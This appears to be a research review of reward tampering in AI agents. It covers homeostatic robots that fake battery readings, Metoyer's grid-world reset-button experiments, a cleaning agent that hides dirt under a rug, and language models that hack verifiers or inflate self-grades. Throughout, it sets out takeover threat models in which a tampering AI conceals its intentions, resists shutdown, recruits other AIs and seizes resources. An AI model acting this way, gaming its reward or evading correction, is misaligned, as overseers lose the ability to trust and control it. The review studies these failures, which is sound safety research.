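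In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) train language models to be risk-averse and test for both problems by measuring how often a model chooses a long shot at a large reward and how often it chooses a small but likelier reward over a better gamble. Faking a battery reading is more like the theft than the attempt to control the universe, because it offers a satiable agent a small reward that may be almost certain.

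### If the robot can try again

The 10 per cent figure assumes that the robot gets one attempt and that failure is permanent. Suppose instead that the homeostatic robot loses 1 point for a single minute after a failed attempt, and can then return to honest work. Failure is then worth −1 + 0.99 × (−10) = −10.9, only slightly worse than never trying. The robot will accept a risk of failure of up to 10/10.9, or about 92 per cent, and will keep trying after each failure if the odds stay the same. A ceiling therefore gives little protection when the agent loses little by failing and can try again.

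The example also sets the penalty for failure at 1 point a minute, although being switched off might be better or worse for the robot than that. And it assumes the robot knows about the fake and how likely it is to work. If the robot had to search for a way to tamper, the homeostatic robot would have no reason to put more than 10 points' worth of effort into finding a perfect fake, whereas the unbounded robot would be willing to put in almost 100 million.

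Most useful robots also get a reward for their main task. Suppose the homeostatic robot earns 0.5 a minute for doing chores, so that honest work is worth 40 instead of −10. If faking the reading leaves it with a flat battery and unable to work, a successful fake is still worth 0, so it has no motive to try. If it can fake the reading and keep doing chores, success is worth 50. It then accepts a risk of failure of up to 10/150, or about 7 per cent, provided that failure would end the chores and it would still lose 1 a minute.

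The reward for chores can therefore weaken or remove the motive to fake a need. But if that reward has no ceiling and the robot can fake it too, limiting the reward for its needs makes almost no difference.

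## What an agent does after a successful fake

Once the household robot has bridged its contacts, its reading stays at 100 and it gains nothing more from the charger. It may then stand still and neglect its chores. It may also guard the panel, because a repair would end the perfect reading. The same robot can do both, staying idle until someone tries to repair the panel.

A robot with an unbounded reward has less reason to stand still after a successful fake. If its faked reading earns a million points a minute, it can gain by finding a way to earn a billion. A homeostatic robot can't improve on a sensed drive of zero, so it can gain only by keeping it there longer.

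### How much defence is worth

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each minute that the owner repairs the sensor, and that the robot then has to work honestly forever. Let S be the return from a fake that nobody ever repairs, W the return from honest work, and h the chance of repair per minute. The risk of repair lowers the robot's expected return by

γh(S − W) / (1 − γ(1 − h))

and the robot will put up to that much effort into removing the risk. The table applies this to two of the robots compared earlier. A successful fake saves the homeostatic robot 0.1 points of effort a minute and earns the unbounded robot a million points a minute.

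| Discount factor per minute | Most the homeostatic robot will spend | Most the unbounded robot will spend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 89,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 9 million |
| 0.9999 | 909 | 9.1 billion |

The capped robot's figures are the same as the homeostatic robot's, because a fake adds 0.1 points a minute for both.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the homeostatic robot will give up at most 0.9 points to defend the fake, as much as it would lose by doing nine minutes of honest work. It might push a cupboard in front of the panel, but it wouldn't fortify the house. With a factor of 0.9999, a reward nearly five days away still counts for half as much as an immediate one, and the robot will give up as much for defence as it would lose by doing six days of honest work. A patient agent can therefore have a strong reason to defend a fake even when it gains very little from it each minute.

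### An agent whose only aim is to survive

Ring and Orseau studied what happens when an agent with a delusion box, which lets it alter its own observations, can also die. Here, the agent's program sits in the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets 1 point at each step if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise.

They then consider a simple case in which the environment can replace the agent's program only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. An optimal reward-seeking agent sets the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, so it gets 1 while its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. The survival agent gets the same rewards and plans over the same number of steps, so the same behaviour is best for both.

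The argument covers an ideal planner that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to end up behaving similarly, but they don't prove it. The equivalence holds even with a ceiling on reward, since no reward in the example exceeds 1.

An agent that aims only to survive may become very passive. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it would never find out whether the action had become harmless.

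The outcome is less clear for the goal-seeking agent, which can score only one point. To fake success, it has to replace its observations of the world, but it may need those observations to stay alive. Ring and Orseau see two likely outcomes. The agent may first make itself safe, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box for as long as it needs to fake success. Or it may pursue the real goal, unless that is so dangerous that the box is the better choice.

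After the goal-seeking agent has scored its point, it has no reason to protect the fake. A homeostatic agent does have a reason, because its needs return and the fake has to keep working for as long as the agent would otherwise have had to meet them.

### From guarding a sensor to controlling people

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI that tampers with its reward would have a reason to control the people around it. They compare the AI to a bear that learned to do tricks for fish as a cub. Once the bear is strong enough to take the fish, it has no reason to do the tricks. An AI that understands its own training may conclude that all its past rewards came from a high number in one memory location. If it can write to that location, it can get the maximum reward at every step, even when it can't do what people ask.

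People might notice the tampering and switch the computer off. According to Bengio and colleagues, the AI's best policy therefore includes stopping them and securing electricity and spare parts, which might require control over much of the economy. The AI would have to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking over, so it would start protecting itself long before it tampered with anything.

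The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* summarizes a similar argument by Cohen and colleagues. In their example, a camera shows an agent a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is. The agent finds by experiment that its reward depends on what the camera sees. It can then always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people who might interfere, so it competes with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth.

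In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that an agent would put in further effort even to raise its probability of getting the maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, because its objective doesn't penalize energy use.

None of these steps requires unbounded reward. In Cohen's example the reward never exceeds 1, and Bengio and colleagues need only assume that tampering earns more than honest work. The steps do require a long planning horizon. An agent that plans five minutes ahead loses nothing if somebody repairs its sensor next week. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't take these steps, and Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness as a possible remedy but have concerns about it.

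The agent will keep adding protection without end only if effort also carries little or no penalty. Cohen's improvement raises the probability of success by 9 × 10⁻⁷. For the capped robot, a permanent fake is worth 100 points, so the improvement is worth 0.00009 points if failure earns nothing. An effort penalty of 0.0001 points would stop the robot from making it. For the unbounded robot, the same improvement is worth 90 points. Cohen says it is unclear how to make an agent treat energy use as a penalty. An explicit penalty is easy to write into the household robot's reward, but the robot might get around it by delegating the work, like the "lazy" AI.

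A ceiling makes more difference to whether the agent risks a takeover, because an agent that already earns most of the maximum without tampering accepts only a small risk of failure. Cohen doubts that an agent unable to take over the world would tamper noticeably, because people would shut it down. The ceiling could therefore deter an agent that was unsure of winning, but it would not deter one that waited until it was almost certain to win, which is what Bengio and colleagues expect an agent to do.

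Other AIs might not be reliable guards either. Cohen points out that if the guards would also tamper with their rewards given the chance, a more advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. Guards with satiable objectives might be especially easy to recruit, since a perfect reading would fully satisfy those objectives.

### Whether a flat battery is a deterrent

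A robot that fakes a full battery reading still runs out of power. This suggests that an agent with a body to maintain should not fake the signals that its needs are met, because it would die from neglecting the needs themselves.

Several researchers see advantages in agents that can be damaged or die. *Emergence of Implicit World Models* (2024) calls avoiding death the most fundamental goal of life and bases that goal on homeostasis. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that vulnerable, mortal agents would learn richer models of the world, avoid irreversible gambles, and care for others whose survival affects their own. Their case is mainly theoretical, and one experiment they cite suggests that vulnerability alone is not enough to make agents help each other. Agents in that experiment that could see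 a partner's needs helped only when those needs counted towards their own drive.

Christov-Moore and colleagues define homeostasis by whether an agent actually avoids states it can't recover from. By this definition, a robot with a dying battery is not in homeostasis, even if its sensor reading is ideal. But its designers would still need a way to measure homeostasis to reward it.

The prospect of real failure deters an agent from faking only if the agent foresees the failure, cares about events that far ahead, and nobody else will keep it running. Its objective must also rank ceasing to exist below continuing to exist.

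An agent can't learn from its own death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this can make AIXI overconfident. An AIXI agent that survives gradually becomes certain that its current course of action won't kill it, however dangerous its environment.

Suppose the robot initially thinks faking is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 1 per cent daily risk of fatal breakdown. After faking for 100 days without a breakdown, it puts the probability that faking is dangerous at only 27 per cent. It can still believe that other actions would be fatal. In an example from the paper, an agent that never jumps off a cliff doesn't become more confident that jumping is safe.

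The robot therefore has to work out the danger from a model of its battery, which requires accurate information about the charge. Gradual damage could give it some warning. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* defines a vulnerable agent as one whose poor condition makes it harder to look after itself. A weak battery might slow the robot's wheels before it stopped them. But slow wheels matter to the robot only if they affect its reward, and it can keep a faked reading at 100 without reaching the charger.

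If the owner plugs the robot in whenever it runs flat, faking is not fatal. Christov-Moore and colleagues define mortality to rule out this kind of rescue. They point out that in ordinary training, a terminal state usually just resets the agent and its environment for another attempt.

Suppose a robot that fakes its reading runs out of charge after ten hours and never runs again, and that its objective assigns no reward or penalty after that. The table compares its returns under an objective that only penalizes sensed deviation and effort with its returns under a capped reward.

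| Reward | Discount factor | Honest work | Faking until flat | Switching off at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.99 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0.9999 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Capped | 0.99 | 90 | 99.8 | 0 |
| Capped | 0.9999 | 9,000 | 582 | 0 |

With the capped reward, the prospect of dying deters a robot from a fatal fake only if the robot is patient, with a discount factor above about 0.996. Patience therefore gives a robot a reason to avoid a fatal fake as well as a reason to defend its fake.

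If the patient robot has a separate gauge for its real charge, it can keep up the fake and recharge just enough to keep running. This may be better for it than either honest work or running flat. The risk of running flat then gives it a reason to maintain the minimum charge it needs to survive, but not to keep its charge at the set-point or do the housework.

With the penalty, the robot does better by faking until its battery is flat than by working honestly, at both discount factors. The higher discount factor doesn't change the result because the robot loses nothing when its battery dies.

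### When ending scores as well as balance

Under a pure penalty, the robot's return is

−(D̂₀ + γD̂₁ + γ²D̂₂ + …)

where the D̂s are its sensed drives. When the robot ceases to exist, no further terms follow, so the rest of the sum is zero. Zero is also the most that a perfectly balanced robot can get. Unless the designers assign a value to ending, the objective treats death and perfect balance as equally good.

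Yoshida and colleagues mention that the drive can be interpreted as compatible with an animal's probability of survival. A high drive would then mean that the animal was close to death. Even then, the penalty applies while the animal is close to death and stops when it dies.

Drive reduction handles death better when the sensor reading is accurate, because stopping early doesn't avoid the loss from an unmet need. But the loss depends on that reading, so if the contacts are still bridged when the battery dies, the last sensed drive is zero and the robot incurs no loss.

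Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied the same effect in universal agents such as AIXI. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the missing probability as the chance of death. They prove that an agent planning with these probabilities behaves exactly as if death led to a reward of 0 at every later step.

An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and it has some better option. If its rewards are always negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore make a self-preserving agent suicidal, although this normally doesn't affect behaviour. Bounding the rewards doesn't determine which kind of agent results, since rewards from 0 to 1 and rewards from −1 to 0 are both bounded.

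The sign of the reward also affects what an agent has reason to protect after a successful fake. The capped robot has a reason to prevent both repair and shutdown, because either would reduce its reward. The robot with the penalty has a reason to prevent repair, after which it would have to do the real task again, but it loses nothing by being shut down. If it can't rule out a repair, it does better to switch itself off. Ring and Orseau's equivalence with a survival agent doesn't apply to this robot, because the equivalence depends on an intact program earning more than an altered one.

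Experiments with learning agents show similar effects. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) trained agents to copy demonstrations by rewarding them for behaving like the demonstrator. When rewards were always positive, the agents failed at every task and continued until time ran out. Agents given only negative rewards did well if completing the task was the only way to end an attempt. If there were other ways to end it, they tended to do so sooner but succeed less often. These agents had no needs and no way to tamper, but their behavior also depended on the value of continuing compared with stopping.

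Designers can correct this by giving the end of an attempt its own value. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) treats the end as a state in which the agent remains forever, and learns a reward for that state from the demonstrations. The household robot's designers could set this reward at −1 a minute, the same as the penalty for a flat battery. The robot with a discount factor of 0.99 would still choose to fake until flat, because that would be worth about −0.24, compared with −10 for honest work. The patient robot would no longer choose a fatal fake, because it would be worth about −9,400, compared with −1,000 for honest work.

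But if the value applies to every ending, it also gives the robot a strong reason to resist being switched off. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest the opposite approach, using negative rewards so that an AI destroys itself once it is capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They think powerful agents with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and they hope vulnerable agents would accept correction because those agents share people's priorities. A robot that survives on a faked reading would share fewer of those priorities, since it would still need electricity but not an accurate sensor or a clean house.

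## What learning agents did when they could reset their own needs

Learning agents may not behave as the tampering gain predicts. In Metoyer's experiments, the reset button was free to use and set all of an agent's needs to zero. Almost all the agents with the button failed their task, although completing it would have earned them more than twice as much reward.

### Two tasks and three needs

Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for testing learning agents. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. It sees only a seven-by-seven patch of the grid. If it succeeds at step t, it gets a task reward of

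1 − 0.9 × t/T

where T is the step limit. It gets nothing if time runs out. The shortest solution to a typical DoorKey layout takes 17 steps and earns about 0.98.

The Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the official description of the task, says the task is hard for classical learning algorithms because the reward is sparse. An agent that starts by moving at random gets no reward until it happens to do every step in the right order. The homeostatic reward can help in the same way as reward shaping.

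The agents had three needs: to see something new, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5 and grew at every step. In the experiments with the button, Metoyer used growth rates of 1/160 and 1/40 per step, so a neglected need reached its maximum after 80 or 20 steps respectively. Seeing something new lowered the first need by 0.1, while picking up the key or opening the door reduced the matching need to 0.

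The drive is the sum of the squared needs and starts at 0.75. Early in an attempt, the agent earns about 0.09 for a new view and about 0.25 for picking up the key. If it presses the button at the first step, it earns the whole 0.75. At the slower growth rate, a second press ten steps later earns it about 0.01, the amount it lost as its needs grew back.

### How the agents learned

Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The policy is a neural network that gives each action a probability. PPO improves the policy by repeating a short cycle, rather than working out the best policy in advance.

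The agent acts using its current policy, and PPO then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the results were than predicted. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. To prevent sudden changes, it removes the benefit of moving an action's probability more than about 20 per cent in one update. It can also add a small reward for randomness, called an entropy bonus, so that the agent keeps trying different actions.

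Each of Metoyer's runs started from a different random seed and lasted 2 million steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. In most runs, he also normalized the advantages, rescaling them within each small batch of experience to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An action's influence on learning then depended on how its advantage compared with the others in the batch. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used a similar step in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*.

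### Two solved runs out of 80

Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of its attempts during the last tenth of training. The table gives the number of solved runs out of 20.

| Task | Growth of needs | Advantages normalized | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 20 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 20 | 0 |
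| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 20 | 0 |

In DoorKey, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button and 2 of 80 with it. In the nine failures without the button, the agents collected reward by repeatedly picking up the key.

With normalization, agents that received only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs and KeyCorridor in all 20. Adding the homeostatic reward, at the slower growth rate, raised the number of solved DoorKey runs to 20, but adding the button as well cut it to 1. On DoorKey, agents therefore did worse with a homeostatic reward they could satisfy by themselves than with the task reward alone.

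The DoorKey agents with the button still picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of their attempts, but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. Their attempts averaged 607 to 635 steps, close to the limit of 640.

They also behaved almost at random. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible actions, and with seven actions it can't exceed 1.946. At the end of training, median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four DoorKey settings with the button, compared with between 0.07 and 1.14 without it.

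A purely random agent would press the button on about 14 per cent of steps, or 91 times in a full attempt. When needs grew at the faster rate, the trained agents pressed it more often than a random agent would, on 27 per cent of steps with normalization and 19 per cent without. At the slower rate, they pressed it less often, on 6 and 10 per cent of steps. Their behavior did not resemble that of Olds's rats, which pressed a pedal thousands of times an hour. Metoyer cautiously suggests that PPO failed to learn the task and that the agents' use of the button adjusted to how fast their needs grew.

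Even so, the agents' needs were almost fully met. When he ran the trained DoorKey agents on 200 layouts, their average drive was between 0.018 and 0.043, compared with 0.75 at the start of each attempt. They earned between 0.694 and 0.722 from their needs, at least 93 per cent of the maximum possible.

### Solving the task would have earned more

An attempt that fails earns no task reward, so its total return can't exceed 0.75, the most any policy can earn from the needs. If any route to the goal earns more than 0.75, the best policy on that layout must complete the task.

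Metoyer looked for such routes on 200 layouts of each task. He found the shortest solution by exhaustive search and replayed it with the needs included. In DoorKey, the shortest route earned at least 1.419 at the slower growth rate and at least 1.187 at the faster one, counting both kinds of reward. Pressing the button once at the start raised these minimums to 1.477 and 1.261. Allowing a second press just before the goal brought the return to at least 1.462 on every layout at both rates. The trained agents earned less than half as much.

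When needs grew by 1/20 at each step, the shortest route earned 0.75 or less on 35 of the 200 DoorKey layouts, because the needs climbed so much on the way. Dropping the key and picking it up again once during the walk raised the return to at least 0.966 on every layout. The button was never tested at this growth rate.

He also calculated the exact best policy for a simplified DoorKey that used a seven-by-five grid and left out the need for new views. At the slower growth rate, this policy presses the button once, at the first step, and reaches the goal in 12 steps. At the faster rate, it presses the button at the start and again just before the goal, which it reaches in 13 steps.

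The button's gains of 0.012 and 0.048 come from this calculation. They are small because the agent would soon relieve most of its needs anyway by picking up the key and opening the door, so pressing the button only brings the relief forward by a few steps.

The calculations assume that the agent can see the whole grid, and Metoyer didn't work out the best policy for an agent with a limited view. But the limited view alone can't explain the failures, since agents with the same view and no button solved the task in most runs. The button also didn't make neglecting the task more rewarding than completing it. The failures therefore came from how the agents learned, rather than from which behaviour their objective rewarded most.

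### Charging for each press

A small penalty on button presses prevented the failure. Metoyer subtracted a fixed amount from an agent's reward each time it pressed the button, and trained 20 agents at each penalty size in DoorKey, with the slower growth rate and normalization.

| Price per press | Runs solved, of 20 | Median share of steps spent pressing | Median length of an attempt | Runs averaging at least one press per attempt |
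|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 635 steps | 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 627 steps | 19 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps | 7 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.1 for pressing the button, every agent learned the task, but more slowly than agents without a button. Their success rate averaged about 60 per cent over training, compared with 90 per cent without the button and 82 per cent with a penalty of 1.

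In the simplified grid, the best policy stops using the button once the penalty for using it exceeds 0.0114 at the slower growth rate or 0.035 at the faster one. The trained agents' behaviour changed somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, a range that includes both thresholds, but Metoyer didn't test any penalties in between. He notes that the threshold in training may be higher because the button relieves three needs in the full task and only two in the simplified one.

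The match with the threshold may be partly a coincidence, because an agent that presses at random loses far more points to pressing than the best policy does. At a penalty of 0.01 per press, its 91 presses lose it 0.91 points, more than the 0.75 it can earn from its needs. The trained agents reduced their pressing to about 27 times per attempt, which still lost them 0.27 points, but most never learned the task. At a penalty of 0.1, 91 presses lose 9.1 points, which strongly favors rare pressing during PPO training, whatever the best policy would do.

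Metoyer predicted that only 3 of the 20 agents would solve the task with a penalty of 0.1, and that 17 would still press the button at least once per attempt. Instead, all 20 solved it and only 7 kept pressing that often.

### Why learning may have failed

Most of the 80 DoorKey agents with the button reached the goal by chance but didn't learn to do so again, so finding it was not the main difficulty. All but one reached it at least once, and half had done so by about step 27,000 of their 2 million training steps. Of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only 7 had partly learned the task and then got worse.

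Metoyer offers an explanation in three parts, which he has not tested:

1. A nearly random agent presses the button often enough to keep its needs low, so it already earns most of what the needs can pay.
2. The homeostatic reward then mainly teaches the agent when to press.
3. Each press brings relief at once, while success is rare. When PPO normalizes the advantages, frequent relief may drown out the occasional reward for reaching the goal.

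Simple arithmetic supports the first part. At the slower growth rate, an agent that presses the button every seven steps lets each need grow to only about 0.04, or 0.002 when squared. The training records fit the second part. After 200,000 steps with normalization, agents pressed the button on 25 per cent of steps at the slower growth rate and 71 per cent at the faster one. These rates later settled at 6 and 27 per cent. So the agents learned something about the button, though they never learned to open the door reliably.

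The third part is harder to check. Without normalization, agents with the button also failed, but so did agents with only the task reward, which solved DoorKey in none of 20 runs. Both groups did too badly for a comparison to show whether normalization made the button more harmful.

The button also makes the homeostatic reward a weaker guide. Without the button, an agent that picks up the key early earns about 0.25. Seven steps after a press, the same action earns only about 0.002, because the need is almost gone. Another of Metoyer's experiments suggests that the homeostatic reward was useful because of this guidance. Agents whose needs never grew back learned DoorKey about as quickly as agents whose needs did, so the benefit seems to come from the first reward for each step towards the goal.

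The button must also have interfered with learning from the task reward. Agents with only that reward lacked this guidance too, yet with normalization they solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs and KeyCorridor in all 20. With the button, the figures were 1 and 0.

Other researchers have found that an objective's best policy does not reliably predict what a learner will do. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines extra rewards that provably leave the best policy unchanged. How much these rewards help depends on the agent's initial estimates of its actions' value and on the task's own rewards. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, describe agents that settle into locally rewarding strategies before they discover safer ones.

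### What the predictions missed

Metoyer recorded his predictions before the test runs in each of four rounds of experiments. He grouped them into 23 hypotheses, and the results did not support 9 of them.

One of his failed predictions was that at least a fifth of the agents that found the goal and later failed would have partly learned the task before getting worse. Only 9 per cent had, so he changed his account of the button and concluded that most of these agents had never learned the task.

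Several of his other predictions about farming also failed. He had a formula for how tempting it should be to keep dropping the key and picking it up, based on the growth of the needs, the discount factor and the size of the homeostatic reward. He used it to predict that lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 would leave at most 2 of 10 agents farming, but 7 did, as many as before. He also suspected that agents farmed because they discovered farming before they discovered the goal. If so, starting them in the same room as the goal early in training should have reduced farming, but 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without this change. He also expected agents to farm in KeyCorridor, but none did so persistently.

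From the third round on, he published a digital fingerprint of each prediction file, which lets readers check that the released file is the one he fingerprinted. He reported the fingerprint times himself, so readers can't independently check that the predictions came before the results. He compared solving routes with the ceiling of 0.75 after all the training runs had finished.

The results also come from only two tasks and one learning algorithm, with almost the same settings throughout. Metoyer considers the strength of the entropy bonus the most important untested setting, because the bonus encourages random behaviour and the agents with the button behaved almost randomly. The button was always within reach, unlike the contacts behind the household robot's panel.

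### The missing comparison with an unbounded reward

Metoyer tested one unbounded reward, a fixed bonus for each event. Without normalization, agents in all 20 runs repeated events to collect the bonus. They picked up the key about 297 times per attempt and earned 77 points from the bonus, whereas reaching the goal earns at most 1.

By contrast, with the homeostatic reward and no button, the agents solved the task in all 100 DoorKey runs without normalization, and none of the runs ended in farming. This is some evidence that a ceiling helps, though the two rewards also differ in other ways. The event bonus is the same size each time, while the homeostatic reward is smaller for a need the agent has just relieved.

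The ceiling didn't always prevent farming either. With normalization, 9 of 20 agents farmed the homeostatic reward when needs grew by 1/40 per step, and 18 of 20 did at 1/30. Unlike farming the event bonus, this was a bad strategy by the agents' own objective. At an even faster growth rate, agents that farmed lost between 1.27 and 1.54 points per attempt, because they kept relieving the same need while the other two stayed near the maximum.

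These experiments don't measure whether a ceiling on reward makes wireheading less likely, because every agent with the reset button had the bounded homeostatic reward. The button appeared in 8 of the 43 sets of runs in the four rounds. Those runs show that agents can fail with a bounded signal they control, but not whether they would do better or worse with an unbounded one.

Counting solved runs might not show much difference between bounded and unbounded rewards, since agents with the bounded reward solved DoorKey in only 2 of 80 runs. The penalty per press needed to restore the task would be more informative. Suppose each press earned a reward of 0.75 however often the agent pressed. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing at every step would be worth about 75 points, so the best policy would neglect the task. The penalty would have to be almost 0.75 per press to change that. With the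 bounded reward, a penalty of 0.1 was enough in practice, and the best policy in the simplified grid gives up the button at a much lower penalty.

The closest existing experiment with an uncapped reward that the agent controls is Burda and colleagues' work on curiosity, in which agents earned reward when they failed to predict what they would see next. In one maze, the agent could get an endless supply of surprises by changing the channel on a television. The television drastically slowed learning, although the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal. But prediction error differs from a homeostatic reward in more than its lack of a ceiling, so comparing the two experiments can't isolate the ceiling's effect.

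### Drugs in Snake and dirt under a rug

An earlier experiment on wireheading used the video game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or its own body. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir added a "drug" that gave the agent a larger immediate reward than an ordinary seed but made the snake grow much more, so it was harder to keep alive. Agents trained with a rewarding drug scored worse than agents for which the drug did nothing, and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, though the difference between drugs and seeds was not significant.

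The experiment doesn't confirm the theory behind it. Behzadan and colleagues derived a condition that should guarantee addiction, and say that one of their settings meets it. The condition requires a certain ratio to exceed 60, but the ratio in that setting is about 5.6. The drug also didn't interfere with how the game calculated reward, so eating it isn't wireheading in the sense used here.

A more recent experiment is closer to faking a reading. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) trained a cleaning agent on a five-by-five grid with four dirty squares and a bin. A sensor counted the squares that didn't look dirty. The agent could carry dirt to the bin in many steps or cover it with a rug in one. Whether covering dirt counts as tampering is as debatable here as it is for the office-cleaning robot of Amodei and colleagues.

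The agent's reward was the change in the sensor's count, plus some guidance towards the dirt and the bin. With only four dirty squares, it could earn at most 4 points from the sensor per attempt, however it got rid of the dirt. After training, it reached a count of 23 out of 24 without taking any dirt to the bin. Osei's figures don't quite agree, because the agent covered only two squares, which should have given a count of 22. Even so, the agent clearly did none of the intended work.

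This failure has a different cause from the one in Metoyer's experiments, where the agents would have earned much more reward by completing their task. Osei's agent got the same reward from the sensor for covering a square as for cleaning it, and covering took less effort, so it had no incentive to clean. The ceiling on reward made no difference because the agent could also reach it by covering squares.

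Osei then subtracted 2 points each time the agent covered dirt and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. The new agent covered nothing and took two of the four pieces of dirt to the bin. But it also trained for 800 attempts instead of 500 and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalties may not fully explain the improvement. The result also comes from one trained agent on a single layout.

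## Language models under capped rewards

Developers train many language models with rewards that have a ceiling. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers a maths or programming problem and a program checks the answer, typically giving 1 point for a pass and 0 for a fail. In other methods, a person or another model grades the answer on a fixed scale. The reward is capped at each step, but this doesn't create a satiable drive because the model can earn more reward on the next problem. These models therefore show what a reward ceiling achieves without needs or set-points.

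Capping the reward does not prevent ordinary reward hacking, because a wrong answer that passes the check receives as much reward as a right one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs they omit. In its language-model experiment, the reward from an imperfect checker rose during training while correctness fell. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately flawed checkers and scored the same answers with an exact checker. In every repeat run, the model trained with one of the flawed checkers received less true reward than a model trained with the exact checker.

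### When a model sets its own grade

The models in those experiments exploited a checker's mistakes but had no control over the checker. Africa and Ting gave models direct control over their reward by letting them grade their own answers. They first proved that tampering beats doing the task under three conditions:

1. Tampering always earns the maximum reward of 1.
2. Honest actions earn at most r on average, where r is less than 1.
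3. The agent can tamper in every situation.

Tampering forever earns a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. One honest action with reward r, followed by the best possible future, is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so if r is always below 1, the agent does best by tampering immediately for any γ. For example, if honest actions earn at most 0.8, taking one before tampering loses the agent at least 0.2.

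The proof relies on the reward ceiling, which ensures that no honest action can lead to more future reward than tampering forever. But it also makes the strong assumptions that tampering carries no penalty and is certain to work, and that honest work can never earn the maximum reward.

For the experiment, Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. They compared three arrangements:

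| Arrangement | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

On summarization, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under Control. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. It reached about 0.92 under Selfgrade, but it was already about 0.55 under Honest, where a higher self-grade did not raise the reward. Control over the reward therefore accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92, and worse summaries may explain some of that. The accuracy score measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, so a reasonable summary can score low and make a fair self-grade look inflated.

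Inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20. The ceiling on self-grades is a simpler explanation for this than Africa and Ting's suggestion that models inflate more when a task is ambiguous. A self-grade can't exceed 1, so inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that classifies 80 per cent of reviews correctly and always gives itself full marks therefore inflates by only 0.20.

Nothing in the Selfgrade arrangement rewarded good answers, so it isn't surprising that Llama mostly abandoned the tasks. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The prompt also asked the models for a grade, so they didn't have to discover a way to tamper.

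Africa and Ting didn't test a self-grade without an upper limit, so their results can't show how much worse one would be. Their training method strengthens answers whose reward beats a running average of recent rewards. Once nearly every grade is close to 1, no answer can beat the average by much, so training hardly changes the model. Without a limit, a higher grade could always beat the average, so training would probably keep pushing grades up.

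### Cheating on pass-or-fail tasks

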